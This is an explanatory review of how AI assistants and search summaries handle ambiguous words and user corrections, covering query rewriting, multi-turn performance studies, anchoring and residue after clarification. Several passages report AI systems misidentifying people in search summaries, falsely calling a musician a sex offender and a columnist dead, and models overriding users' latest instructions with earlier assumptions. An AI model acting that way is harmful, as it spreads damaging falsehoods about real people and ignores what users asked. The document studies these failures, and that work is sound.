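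None of this is direct evidence about ambiguity. In one example, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over Marie de' Medici. The two women have different names, and the model picked the wrong person rather than misinterpreting either name.

### How Google defines a dominant interpretation

Search engines face the crane problem all the time, because many people type only a word or two. Google (2025) publishes guidelines for the people it pays to rate search results, and these sort the possible meanings of a query by how many users have them in mind:

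- A dominant interpretation is what most users mean. Not every query has one.
- A common interpretation is what many or some users mean.
- A minor interpretation is what fewer users mean. It is "reasonable" if it still deserves a place in the results and "unlikely" if very few users could want it.
- A no-chance interpretation is one that almost nobody has in mind, such as an overheated pet for "hot dog".

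For American users, the computer company is the dominant interpretation of "apple", and the fruit is a common one. "Mercury" has no dominant interpretation, since the planet and the chemical element are both common.

These definitions depend on what users want rather than what texts mention, and a query's likely meanings can change with time and place. In the guidelines' example, "George Bush" meant the 41st president to someone searching in 1994 and the 43rd to someone searching in 2004. "Verbena" means a plant to most people, but near Austin, Texas, it may also mean a restaurant.

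A very helpful page can earn the second-highest rating for any dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation, while a page for an unlikely one gets the second-lowest at best. The top rating is reserved for queries that seek one specific result. For the query "crane", a good page about the bird could therefore rate as well as a good page about the machine. For "crane bird height", a page about tower cranes should rate poorly, and the guidelines warn that users get frustrated when results ignore important words.

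According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, Google added examples of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, to its guidelines for search quality raters in September 2025 but didn't change its overall guidance. Raters use the guidelines to judge results, and the guidelines don't reveal how Google ranks pages. Google (2023) says the ratings help it evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence ranking.

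The definitions also assume that there is a complete query to interpret, but "How tall are they?" is incomplete until a program works out who "they" are.

### How a search can lose the correction

Conversational search usually handles such a follow-up in three steps. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) writes the first two roughly like this:

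rewritten query = M(earlier questions and answers, current message)

pages = the K best matches for the rewritten query

M is a model that rewrites the current message as a query that makes sense by itself. A retriever uses the query to find and rank pages, and a language model uses those pages to write the answer. Commercial products may add or combine steps, but the separation matters because the retriever receives only the rewritten query, not the user's correction.

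Suppose a search assistant first summarised pages about construction cranes. The user wrote "I mean the bird", got the bird's weight, and now asks, "How tall are they?" A good rewrite of that question would be "How tall is a crane, the bird, when standing?" "How tall are cranes?" also replaces the pronoun and makes sense without the conversation, but it is a bad rewrite because it doesn't say which kind of crane, so the user is back to the ambiguous question they started with.

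The message "I mean the bird" is also hard to rewrite because it contains neither "crane" nor "weigh". The rewriter has to go back to the original question and add the new sense. If it searches only for "the bird", the search leaves out the original question.

Instructions for rewriting can make such losses more likely. The prompt in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a research competition, tells the model to remove conversational filler and gives "No, I meant..." as an example. Removing those words does no harm if the words after them, such as "bird", stay in the search. But the prompt's own worked example seems to lose the correction. A user asks who takes photos of planes in the air, then adds, "No, I meant photos in the air." The recommended rewrite asks who takes photos of airplanes "while they are in the air". The user seems to have meant photos taken from the air,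 but the most natural reading of the rewrite is still photos of planes in flight.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier messages change an assistant's answers, makes the general point that a rewritten request may preserve what the user wants but drop the evidence of whether they accepted or later corrected something the assistant proposed. That evidence can depend on the order of the messages and who wrote each one.

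Some systems also generate a possible answer to guide the search. *CompCQR* (2026) uses the conversation to produce one along with the rewritten query. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), the model can write a short hypothetical passage from its own knowledge, which adds words that a relevant page is likely to contain. A passage about long legs and wetlands would steer the search toward the bird even if the query just said "cranes". But if the passage borrows from the earlier answer about machines, it may add "jib" and "counterweight" to the search, carrying over the wrong sense before the retriever has found any pages.

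The multi-step system can also inspect the results and try a different query if they cover only construction equipment. This helps only if the model inspecting the results still has the information that the user wants birds. Without it, the model could count ten good pages about tower cranes as a successful search.

Losses can also happen during retrieval. The query "How tall are cranes?" doesn't specify the bird, so pages about machines may take most of the top places. Adding "bird" should help a great deal, but AmbER suggests it may not always be enough. Its questions contained the information needed to find the right page, but the retrievers still favoured popular namesakes.

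At the last step, a model can interpret the correction correctly and still write about the wrong thing. It may have the whole transcript, including "I mean the bird", but receive only pages about tower cranes. It could search again, tell the user that the results don't fit, or answer from what it learned in training. If its instructions are to rely on the pages, though, it may well summarise them. The summary could be faithful to every page and still give the height of a tower crane instead of the bird's height. If the retriever returns pages about both, the model may fail to keep them apart, giving the bird's height and then adding a fact about lifting capacity.

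Even if the search returns ten pages about birds, the model's first answer is still in the transcript, and the model could anchor on it and describe the machine again. Whatever the cause, the user sees much the same result, with the assistant going back to machines after being corrected. A new search for "How tall is a crane, the bird?" can help narrow the cause. If it also returns tower cranes, the search has a problem that doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. If it returns birds, the follow-up search probably lost the correction, or the earlier answer affected the summary.

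### Summaries that confuse people

Several people have found details of someone else's life in summaries about themselves. Google's AI summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender after mixing up information about him with the criminal record of another man with the same last name. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert after organisers saw the claim online. Google later changed the results. MacIsaac has sued Google for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

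A similar case involved AI Mode, a Google search feature that takes follow-up questions. On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen, Germany, ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of an answer about a local doctor. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) explains that the answer used true facts about a different man. This error would be expected if a model summarised accurate pages about the wrong person, though a model could also have mixed up the two men while writing.

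The case of the American humour columnist Dave Barry looks more like a failure to accept a correction. In July 2025, Google told people who searched for Barry that he had died the previous November. It had apparently confused him with another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester, Massachusetts. According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, after the columnist reported the error, the search summary first removed accurate information about his career, then described the activist instead. Later it listed the columnist as alive, then dead again, then alive.

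Barry sent his corrections through a feedback form and a separate help chat. The summary was not a reply to him, and there is no sign that the model that wrote each new version had read his messages, so this was not a relapse in the sense used for the crane conversation. AI Overviews can also change from one search to the next without any correction. When TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* later put the question to Google, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com, all six gave the right answer.

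Popularity doesn't explain the mistake either, because the columnist is much better known than the activist. The mix-up also doesn't explain the November 2024 date in the summary, which fits neither man, since the activist died in 2016 according to PPC Land.

Cases like these show that search summaries can mistake one person for another, but not how often they do. None of them documents a summary that kept the wrong person after the user corrected it in the same conversation, and no published study seems to have measured this in a search product. To find out where the correction was lost, researchers would need the rewritten queries and the retrieved pages as well as the answers, and users normally see only some of these.

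## How the first answer influences later ones

In the odds calculation for the crane conversation, "I mean the bird" reduced the machine's probability to about 2 percent. That calculation left out the assistant's own answer about tonnage and counterweights, which is still in the transcript when the model writes its next reply. Suppose the model treats that answer as evidence of what the user meant, and that it favours the machine by 50 to 1:

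odds (machine : bird) = 4/1 × 50/1 × 1/200 = 1

The odds are now even, so the probability of the machine sense has risen from 2 percent to 50 percent. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. The calculation illustrates how an earlier answer could cancel a clear correction, not a measured mechanism.

An ideal reader would use 1 instead of 50. The assistant wrote about the machine because of the question and its own habits, and it would have written the same answer whichever kind of crane the user meant, so the answer adds no information about the user. Treating it as evidence counts the frequency of the machine sense twice, once directly and once through the answer that frequency produced. This is anchoring, in which an earlier answer influences later ones more than the evidence in it justifies.

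How the user reacts to the answer is evidence of what they meant, though. Suppose nobody who meant the machine would object to an answer about it, but nine in ten people who meant the bird would. If the user carries on without objecting, the odds in favour of the machine rise from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, and the assistant is right to keep that reading. A user's silence is usually evidence for the assistant's reading, which matters in experiments where simulated users never object.

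The calculation also suggests that anchoring should weaken after a good second answer. When the user asks "How tall are they?", the transcript contains one answer about machines and one about birds. If the two answers have equal influence, they cancel out and the machine sense returns to 2 percent. A relapse would then need another cause, such as a first answer much longer than the second.

### Why text teaches a model to keep a sense

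A language model learns to predict text, and in most text a word keeps the sense in which the writer first used it. An article that mentions a crane on a building site is unlikely to use "crane" for a bird three paragraphs later. Gale, Church and Yarowsky named this regularity "one sense per discourse" in 1992, where a discourse is a single connected text. Their evidence was 82 pairs of occurrences of nine ambiguous words, according to *One Homonym per Translation* (Hauer and Kondrak, 2020).

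The rule is much weaker for ambiguous words in general. In 1998 Krovetz found that it held for only 67 percent of them in the hand-labelled texts of SemCor. Many of those words have closely related senses that a writer can easily mix, and Krovetz suggested that the rule might apply only to homonyms.

Hauer and Kondrak tested that suggestion on the same collection, SemCor. They compiled a list of English homonyms from dictionaries and found every document in which one appeared, which gave 2,126 pairs of a word and a document. Only 14 pairs seemed to mix unrelated meanings, and five of those were errors in the labels or in the grouping of senses. The nine real exceptions involved words such as "bank", "port" and "yard". The suggestion therefore held for 99.6 percent of the pairs.

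That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes documents that use a word only once and so can't mix its meanings. Hauer and Kondrak count these as support because the writer may have chosen a synonym to avoid confusion. The share must be lower among documents that repeat the word. "Crane" wouldn't qualify for their list, which requires meanings with separate origins, because the machine was named after the bird. But they expect the result to hold for words like "staff", whose two meanings (a pole and a group of employees) share an origin, since few speakers know where words come from.

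Even under a weaker version of the rule, in which a repeated word keeps its sense 98 percent of the time, one use of "crane" for the machine would make the odds 49 to 1 that the next use also meant the machine. That is a sensible prediction for an ordinary article, but a chat transcript has two writers, and one of them guessed what the other meant. A model that treats the transcript like an article will give the assistant's guess the weight that a writer's own earlier usage deserves. This is a plausible source of anchoring, but the SemCor result is about how people write and doesn't show that chat models make this mistake.

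### One earlier sentence

An experiment with ChatGPT shows that a single earlier use of a word can change how a model interprets it later. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) used word-meaning priming, a method from psychology. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 44 sentences to read, then a series of ambiguous words, and asked for an associated word for each. They tested whether, after reading about a man accepting a post in an accountancy firm, it would respond to "post" with a word like "work" or one like "mail".

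With no earlier sentence, ChatGPT's associations matched the sense under test 33 percent of the time. This rose to 53 percent after a sentence that used the word in that sense, but only to 38 percent when the sentence used a synonym instead ("accepted the job"), a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the effect therefore came from the word itself, not the topic of the sentence. Vicuna, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern, rising from 15 percent to 32 percent after the word and to 19 percent after a synonym.

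Frequency can't explain this, because the sentences favoured a sense that the models usually didn't choose on their own. The reversed crane conversation is similar in that the earlier text favours one sense and frequency favours the other.

The effect was modest, however. Going from 33 to 53 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Replacing 50 with 2.3 in the crane calculation gives the machine sense a probability of about 4 percent after the correction, so an effect of that size would hardly matter. But a hundred-word answer about machinery may well have a stronger effect than one sentence among 44. ChatGPT also only read these sentences, whereas the assistant in the crane conversation wrote the misleading answer itself. Finally, Cai and colleagues never told the model that a different sense was intended.

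### The same task in one message or several

Most research on how earlier answers affect later ones uses longer tasks with answers that a program can check. The most influential study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), split existing test problems into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed one piece per message.

In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, which is correct for the messages so far. The answer to the full problem is five hours, because melting reduces the rate to 12 snowballs an hour. To reach it, the model has to redo the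 calculation with its earlier answer of "three hours" still in the transcript.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models that were current in early 2025. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 90 percent to 65 percent. Across all models and tasks, the drop averaged 39 percent of the score the model got when given the whole instruction at once.

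Splitting the instruction might have lost information or made the wording harder to follow. To check, Laban and colleagues also put all the pieces into one message as a list. This single-turn control shows what the model can do without the earlier conversation. Scores with the list averaged 95.1 percent of those for the original instruction. On the arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 91.7 with the original wording, 89.7 with the list and 70.7 with the pieces spread over several messages.

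Each model attempted each task ten times. In the split conversations, the score in a model's best runs fell by only 16 percent on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go. When the randomness in their word choice was set as low as possible, the gap was still about 30 points. Laban and colleagues think that small early differences grow as each answer builds on the ones before it.

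Their analysis of the conversations identified several habits that contribute to the drop:

- The models offered complete answers too early, filling in missing details with assumptions.
- They relied too heavily on earlier wrong answers, and their later answers grew longer as they added to them.
- They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.
- They wrote at length, which introduced still more assumptions. The two reasoning models wrote answers that were a third longer than the others' and did no better.

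In one variant that is closer to a correction, the user ended a split conversation by telling the assistant that its earlier answers were wrong, restating every piece and asking it to try again. Scores improved but stayed below those for the single-message list. The last message contained everything in the list, which suggests that the earlier conversation caused the remaining gap.

Laban and colleagues found a large drop in performance when they split instructions across just two messages, which is all a user needs to ask about cranes and then say "I mean the bird." They tested this with only two models and 31 unusually complicated instructions, so the result may not apply to every two-message exchange. The main difference from the crane conversation is that their simulated user only adds information, such as the fact that Jay's snowballs melt, whereas "I mean the bird" replaces one subject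 with another.

More recent models still show the effect. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the same six tasks on five models. Splitting the instruction lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) extended the design to users who also revise their request or change direction partway through, and again found substantial drops across model families.

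### Reasonable guesses and silent users

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that early assumptions are a defect. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and the training often penalises evasive replies. When a request is incomplete, answering for the most typical user is then a sensible strategy, and it spares people a long series of questions. Much the same argument supports answering about the machine when someone asks what a crane weighs.

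They divide the assistant's task into two parts:

P(answer | transcript) = sum over possible intentions of P(answer | intention) × P(intention | transcript)

P(answer | intention) reflects how well the model can do the task once it knows what the user wants, and P(intention | transcript) reflects how well it can work out what the user wants. A model that knows a lot about birds can still fail the crane user if it assigns too little probability to the bird. Liu and colleagues argue that split conversations damage the second ability and leave the first intact. In their own tests on four of the tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90 percent to 48.5 percent, so the problem also affected a more capable model. They also presented the pieces in a natural order, which rules out jumbled information as the cause.

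The most important part of Liu and colleagues' argument is their criticism of the simulated users, who never say that an assumption is wrong. They just supply the next piece of information, which the assistant may take as approval. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using rules it draws from failed conversations. One such rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is dissatisfied with it. This rule suits the benchmark but works poorly in ordinary conversation, where people who get a satisfactory answer often just move on.

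The benchmark therefore penalises models partly for interpreting omissions in the usual way. But Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the user's intention is impossible to recover because the information is missing from the transcript. That is true halfway through a conversation, but by the end the user has revealed every piece. Models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list in a single message, so something about receiving them over several messages, with the assistant's answers in between, must cause the difference.

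Liu and colleagues' defence of early guesses also doesn't cover the second failure in the crane conversation. It may excuse an assistant that answers about the machine before the user objects, or that keeps doing so while the user says nothing. But the second failure came after the user had written "I mean the bird", so the assistant can't have been misreading silence.

### Tracing errors to earlier answers

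If earlier answers are the cause, their mistakes should reappear in later ones. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that built AmbER) looked for such repetitions. They call a model's tendency to stick to its previous reasoning when it gets new instructions "contextual inertia".

One of their examples concerns the cost of John's physical therapy. The user reveals that John went twice a week for six weeks, that each session lasted two hours and, in the last message, that an hour cost $125. The total is $3,000, but the model's final answer was $600. In an earlier answer, it had invented an insurance policy covering 80 percent of the cost, though the user never mentioned insurance. It is hard to see how the 80 percent could have reached the final answer except through the transcript, whereas a repeated slip in arithmetic could be a coincidence.

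To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer and classify the root cause as an earlier wrong answer, an earlier answer that looked right but misled the model, or a new mistake in the last reply. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90 percent of cases to earlier answers. The share was also above 70 percent for two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and o3.

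Chen and colleagues included only tasks that the model got right more than 70 percent of the time when it received them in a single message. This sensibly excludes tasks that were too hard, but it also removes many errors that would have had other causes, so the percentages apply only to failures on tasks the model can normally do. They also depend on another model's judgement of what caused an error, and the same mistake appearing in two answers does not prove that one caused the other.

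In another comparison, GPT-4o rated how closely the reasoning in the final answer resembled that in the answer before it. The resemblance was strong in most conversations, and about equally strong whether they ended well or badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it groups conversations by outcome. Conversations in which the model abandoned bad reasoning and recovered counted as successes, so the failures were bound to include many in which the model stuck with bad reasoning.

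Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the user first gave wrong numbers and then corrected them. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent compared with a single message, against more than 20 percent when the user supplied missing information. When models had eight attempts and needed only one correct answer, the losses shrank to about 2 percent and under 7 percent, respectively. The models could still solve most of these problems after a correction, but were less likely to do so on any one attempt. The researchers then trained models to reduce these losses, using the models' single-message answers as a guide.

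### Removing or replacing the old answers

A more direct test is to change the assistant's earlier answers, keep the user's messages unchanged, and see whether the next answer improves. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with both real conversations and split tasks.

Leaving out the assistant's past answers recovered part of the lost accuracy on split arithmetic problems. The results were more mixed in real conversations, where Huang and colleagues replaced each past answer with a short note that a response had been provided. A model judge found that the new replies stayed on topic about as well as replies based on the full transcript, but were slightly lower in quality. More than a third of users' later messages made sense on their own, so the old answers were often unnecessary. But the assistant needs its old answers to respond to other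 messages, such as one saying that the second reference in a list it gave isn't working.

They also looked for what they call context pollution, in which errors or habits from an earlier answer spread to later ones. In one example, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a simple map, and later asks for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model switches to t-SNE but keeps a setting it chose for UMAP, which introduces a bug. This setting is residue, like "model and configuration" in an answer about birds.

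Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 real conversations, and flagged 14.3 percent of them. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was intent override, in which the assistant follows the assumptions or structure of an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. Reused code that was wrong or in the wrong programming language accounted for 30 cases, and repeated false facts for 27. Many of the 729 replies answered ordinary follow-up questions, so these figures don't measure how often corrections fail.

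For these three types, Huang and colleagues replaced all earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or random computer code, and had GPT-5.2 reply again. None of the 96 flagged problems remained. They conclude that the content of the earlier answers caused the problems, not the length of the transcript.

The conclusion is probably right, but a result of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply can hardly repeat a false fact about a novel if the transcript no longer contains it. The test also didn't have GPT-5.2 try again with the original transcript, which might have removed some of the problems too. A reply without pollution can still be bad. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised that its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text", apparently mistaking the filler for its own work.

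Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on the split tasks. They took finished conversations, replaced every answer before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027. Splitting the instruction had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so replacing the old answers recovered only around a seventh of the loss.

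This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks graded as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised the score by 0.223 on function calls but lowered it by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it needs changes. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its old answers, while the other four models did better. The gains didn't come from shortening the transcript. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original answer raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

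To find out which answers mattered, Li and colleagues then replaced them one at a time and had the model continue from there. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the whole instruction. In 63.7 percent of these, at least one replacement raised the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5 percent of replacements helped, 57.6 percent changed nothing and 10.8 percent did harm. How close an answer was to the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped.

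Because these conversations had gone badly, some would have gone better on a second attempt anyway. To check this, Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, without replacing any answers. Replacing one answer raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning alone, so the gain wasn't just luck. But the gain was unreliable. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the plain rerun, 35 did worse and the rest made no difference.

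They also looked inside Qwen3-14B for a sign that an earlier answer was influencing the result. When replacing an answer helped, it changed the model's internal vectors at later points in the conversation slightly more than when replacing it had no effect. But no single measurement identified the influential answers across all tasks. Attention, the weight the model put on an answer's text, didn't distinguish answers whose replacement helped from those whose replacement had no effect.

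### Why the figures differ

The main results look contradictory until one compares what each of them counts.

| Study | Figure | What it measures | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 70–90% | Errors that a model judge traced to earlier answers | Failures on tasks the model usually gets right in one message |
| Huang and colleagues | 14.3% | Replies that a model judge flagged for context pollution | 150 real conversations |
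| Li and colleagues | 0.027 | Average gain in score after replacing all earlier answers | 2,973 split-task conversations, including successes |
| Li and colleagues | 63.7% | Conversations with at least one answer whose replacement helped | 237 selected conversations that had gone badly |

The choice of conversations accounts for much of the difference. On the 40 Qwen conversations, all of which had gone badly, replacing every earlier answer raised the score by 0.358 compared with just writing the last answer again. Across all models and conversations, the same replacement raised it by 0.027. Replacing earlier answers can hardly make a failed conversation worse, but it can remove useful work from a successful one. Chen and colleagues examined only failures, so their percentages can't show how often an earlier answer led to a success.

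The 63.7 percent also reflects repeated chances, since each conversation had about six answers to replace and one improvement was enough to count. Li and colleagues identified the harmful answers only by trying each replacement and scoring the result. An assistant would first have to know which answer to drop, so it might not be able to fix nearly two thirds of bad conversations this way.

The studies make a good case that earlier answers cause some later errors. Chen and colleagues' examples show mistakes passing from one answer to the next, and the replacement experiments show that changing an earlier answer can change the outcome even when the user's messages stay the same. But removing earlier answers recovers only a small part of the drop in split conversations on average, and often does harm, so the studies don't support blaming those answers for the whole drop.

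None of these experiments involved word senses, and the crane conversation differs from them in two ways, with opposite implications for removing the first answer. In a programming task, an early draft may be half right, so erasing it can discard useful work. The answer about tonnage is useless after "I mean the bird", which suggests that removing it would help more than Li and colleagues' average implies. However, the crane user rejects the first answer outright, which the split-task users never did during the conversation. If a model gives that correction its proper weight, the first answer doesn't need to be removed.

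## What models do with a correction

How well the crane user's correction works may depend on what it contains. The user can reject the first reading ("not the machine"), name the intended sense ("the bird"), or do both ("the bird, not the machine").

### Rejecting, naming or both

A correction that names the intended sense is clear for any word, but one that only rejects a sense is clear only if a single other sense is left. Suppose a user asks about moles, gets an answer about the chemist's unit and writes "not the unit". The user could still mean the animal or the skin blemish. In the encyclopedia that Yarowsky counted, the animal accounts for 46 of the 59 uses of those two senses, or 78 percent. If users' questions follow the same proportions, an assistant that obeys the correction and picks the animal would still be wrong about one time in five. "Not the machine" is a safer correction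 for "crane", because the bird is the only other common sense, though the user might mean a person called Crane.

When users correct a model, they seem to say what they want. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes eight corrections that students sent to ChatGPT, including the Hammett message that Ammari and colleagues also published. In all eight, the student says what they want, and five of the messages begin with "no". In two, the student also says what to leave out. For example, one asked ChatGPT not to "make dfs" but to put its code directly in the main method. The researchers chose these messages as illustrations, so the sample doesn't show how common each form is.

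A message can also name the intended sense without saying that anything went wrong. Balaraman and colleagues paid crowd workers to write two corrections for each of 3,305 short conversations. In one, the user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system answers Elsa, and the user writes, "no I mean the name of the younger sister". Of the 100 messages the researchers inspected, 80 were explicit corrections like this one. The others were closer to "what about the name of the younger sister?", which could just as well be a new question. Similarly, a user who writes "What about the bird?" may be happy to see the bird compared with a tower crane, so a mention of the machine in the next answer isn't necessarily residue from the earlier answer.

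### Objecting without saying what was meant

In the least informative objection, the user neither names the intended sense nor says which reading was wrong. In their mathematics conversations, Lachenmaier and colleagues used three such challenges, none of which contained the right answer: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated in it, and "Shouldn't it be 36?"

About half of the questions had no answer, so any number a model gave for those was wrong. The ranges below are percentages and cover the three challenges.

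| Model | Right answers kept, answerable questions | Wrong answers kept, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5 | 73.1–76.7 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7 | 76.7–92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3 | 43.0–48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1 | 43.5–51.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2 | about 40 (first two challenges) |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek often changed both. Claude came closest to the ideal of keeping right answers and reconsidering wrong ones, but it was easy to mislead when a question had no answer. When asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", it corrected only 13 percent of its wrong answers to such questions and replaced another 39 percent with new wrong ones.

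On questions that had an answer, GPT-4o kept 72 to 73 percent of its wrong answers, Phi-4 kept 75 to 82 percent, and Claude kept 57 to 59 percent. The Claude figure covers only about 50 questions, because Claude had answered the rest correctly. DeepSeek corrected 62 to 70 percent of its errors.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference only for some models. Mistral kept 92 percent of its right answers when the challenge repeated the answer, but 64 percent when the challenge was just "Are you sure?" For GPT-4o, the wording hardly mattered.

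Suppose the crane user responds to the tonnages with "Are you sure?" A careful model would check the figures, find that they are right for a tower crane, and confirm them. Checking the answer won't reveal that the model misunderstood the question, so keeping the machine reading is reasonable here, as it was after "That doesn't sound right". These results therefore give users a reason to name the sense they want, but they can't show what happens after users name it.

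### Whether naming the rejected sense keeps it active

Telling people not to think of a white bear tends to make them think of one. If language models responded the same way, the correction "the bird, not the machine" would work less well than "the bird" alone.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for this effect. Each prompt gave a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and then an instruction not to mention a word, such as "Eiffel". After up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word. Most of the models were more likely to produce it soon after the instruction than after the longest stretch of text, especially when that text was about the same topic. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, a comparatively recent model, which showed little of the effect or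 even the reverse.

Mann and colleagues conclude that telling a model to avoid a word makes the word more likely, but their main comparison doesn't quite show this. They compare a recent instruction with a distant one, and a word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, regardless of how it was used. An instruction to *include* the Eiffel Tower might produce the same pattern. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions.

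Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used better comparisons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe, say, an arctic environment, and either added nothing, told it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They did this for 17 concepts. When told to include the concept, the model named it 48.3 percent of the time. With no instruction it did so 10.0 percent of the time, and when told to avoid it, never. (The zero may be partly by design, since the study dropped replies containing the forbidden word from its analyses of those prompts.)

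The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's internal vectors. The concept was easiest to detect when the model had been asked to include it, somewhat harder when it had been told to avoid it, and much harder when the prompt never mentioned it. Telling the model to avoid a concept therefore didn't erase it, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained the words, but it didn't backfire the way telling people not to think of a white bear does. The effect on the model's writing was small. Replies to prompts that forbade a concept were about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to it in meaning than replies to prompts that didn't mention it. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

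Neither study tested corrections, and no one seems to have directly compared "the bird", "not the machine" and "the bird, not the machine". But the crane transcript already contains a hundred words about tonnage and counterweights before the user objects, so one more mention of the machine probably adds little. Rejecting the machine also makes clear that the user doesn't want the two senses compared. On this evidence, there is no good reason to avoid naming the rejected sense.

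### What remains after a clear correction

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed study of residue. It describes a user who asks an assistant to "polish this memo for tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a launch failed. The assistant accepts the correction but edits the draft it wrote for executives. The new version includes root causes and fixes, but it still presents the failure as a learning moment and blurs the technical details.

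Lin and colleagues think this happens because the model commits to one interpretation before it has enough evidence, then patches its existing answer after a correction when it should start again. To test this, they generated 290 short writing, planning and coding tasks and wrote another 50 by hand. Each task starts with a request that has several plausible readings, and a later message settles which one the user meant. They ran the tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the results, including a score for residue.

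The first test varied the order of the information. Pro succeeded on 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the rates were 55.4 and 45.7 percent. Both did best with the full request, Pro at 54.2 percent and Flash at 62.3 percent, so they failed many of these tasks for reasons unrelated to any correction.

The order effect is consistent with early commitment but doesn't establish it. When the clarification comes last, a model that gives too much weight to the latest message might follow it and neglect details in the original request. That would lower success even if the model hadn't committed to the old reading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated their explanation from such recency effects. They also report that residue didn't rise steadily from one version to the next in every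 model, which it should have done if early commitment were the only cause.

The type of task mattered more than the order. The success and residue columns below come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The other two columns come from a separate experiment that tested whether models acknowledge a correction in words and whether they act on it.

| Task | Success (%) | Residue score | Acknowledged (%) | Revised (%) |
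|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Code had about twice as much residue as writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program affects its interfaces, data formats and order of operations, so changing one line isn't enough. A model's reply may acknowledge the new requirement while its code keeps a function's old inputs. A wrong assumption is easier to edit out of an essay.

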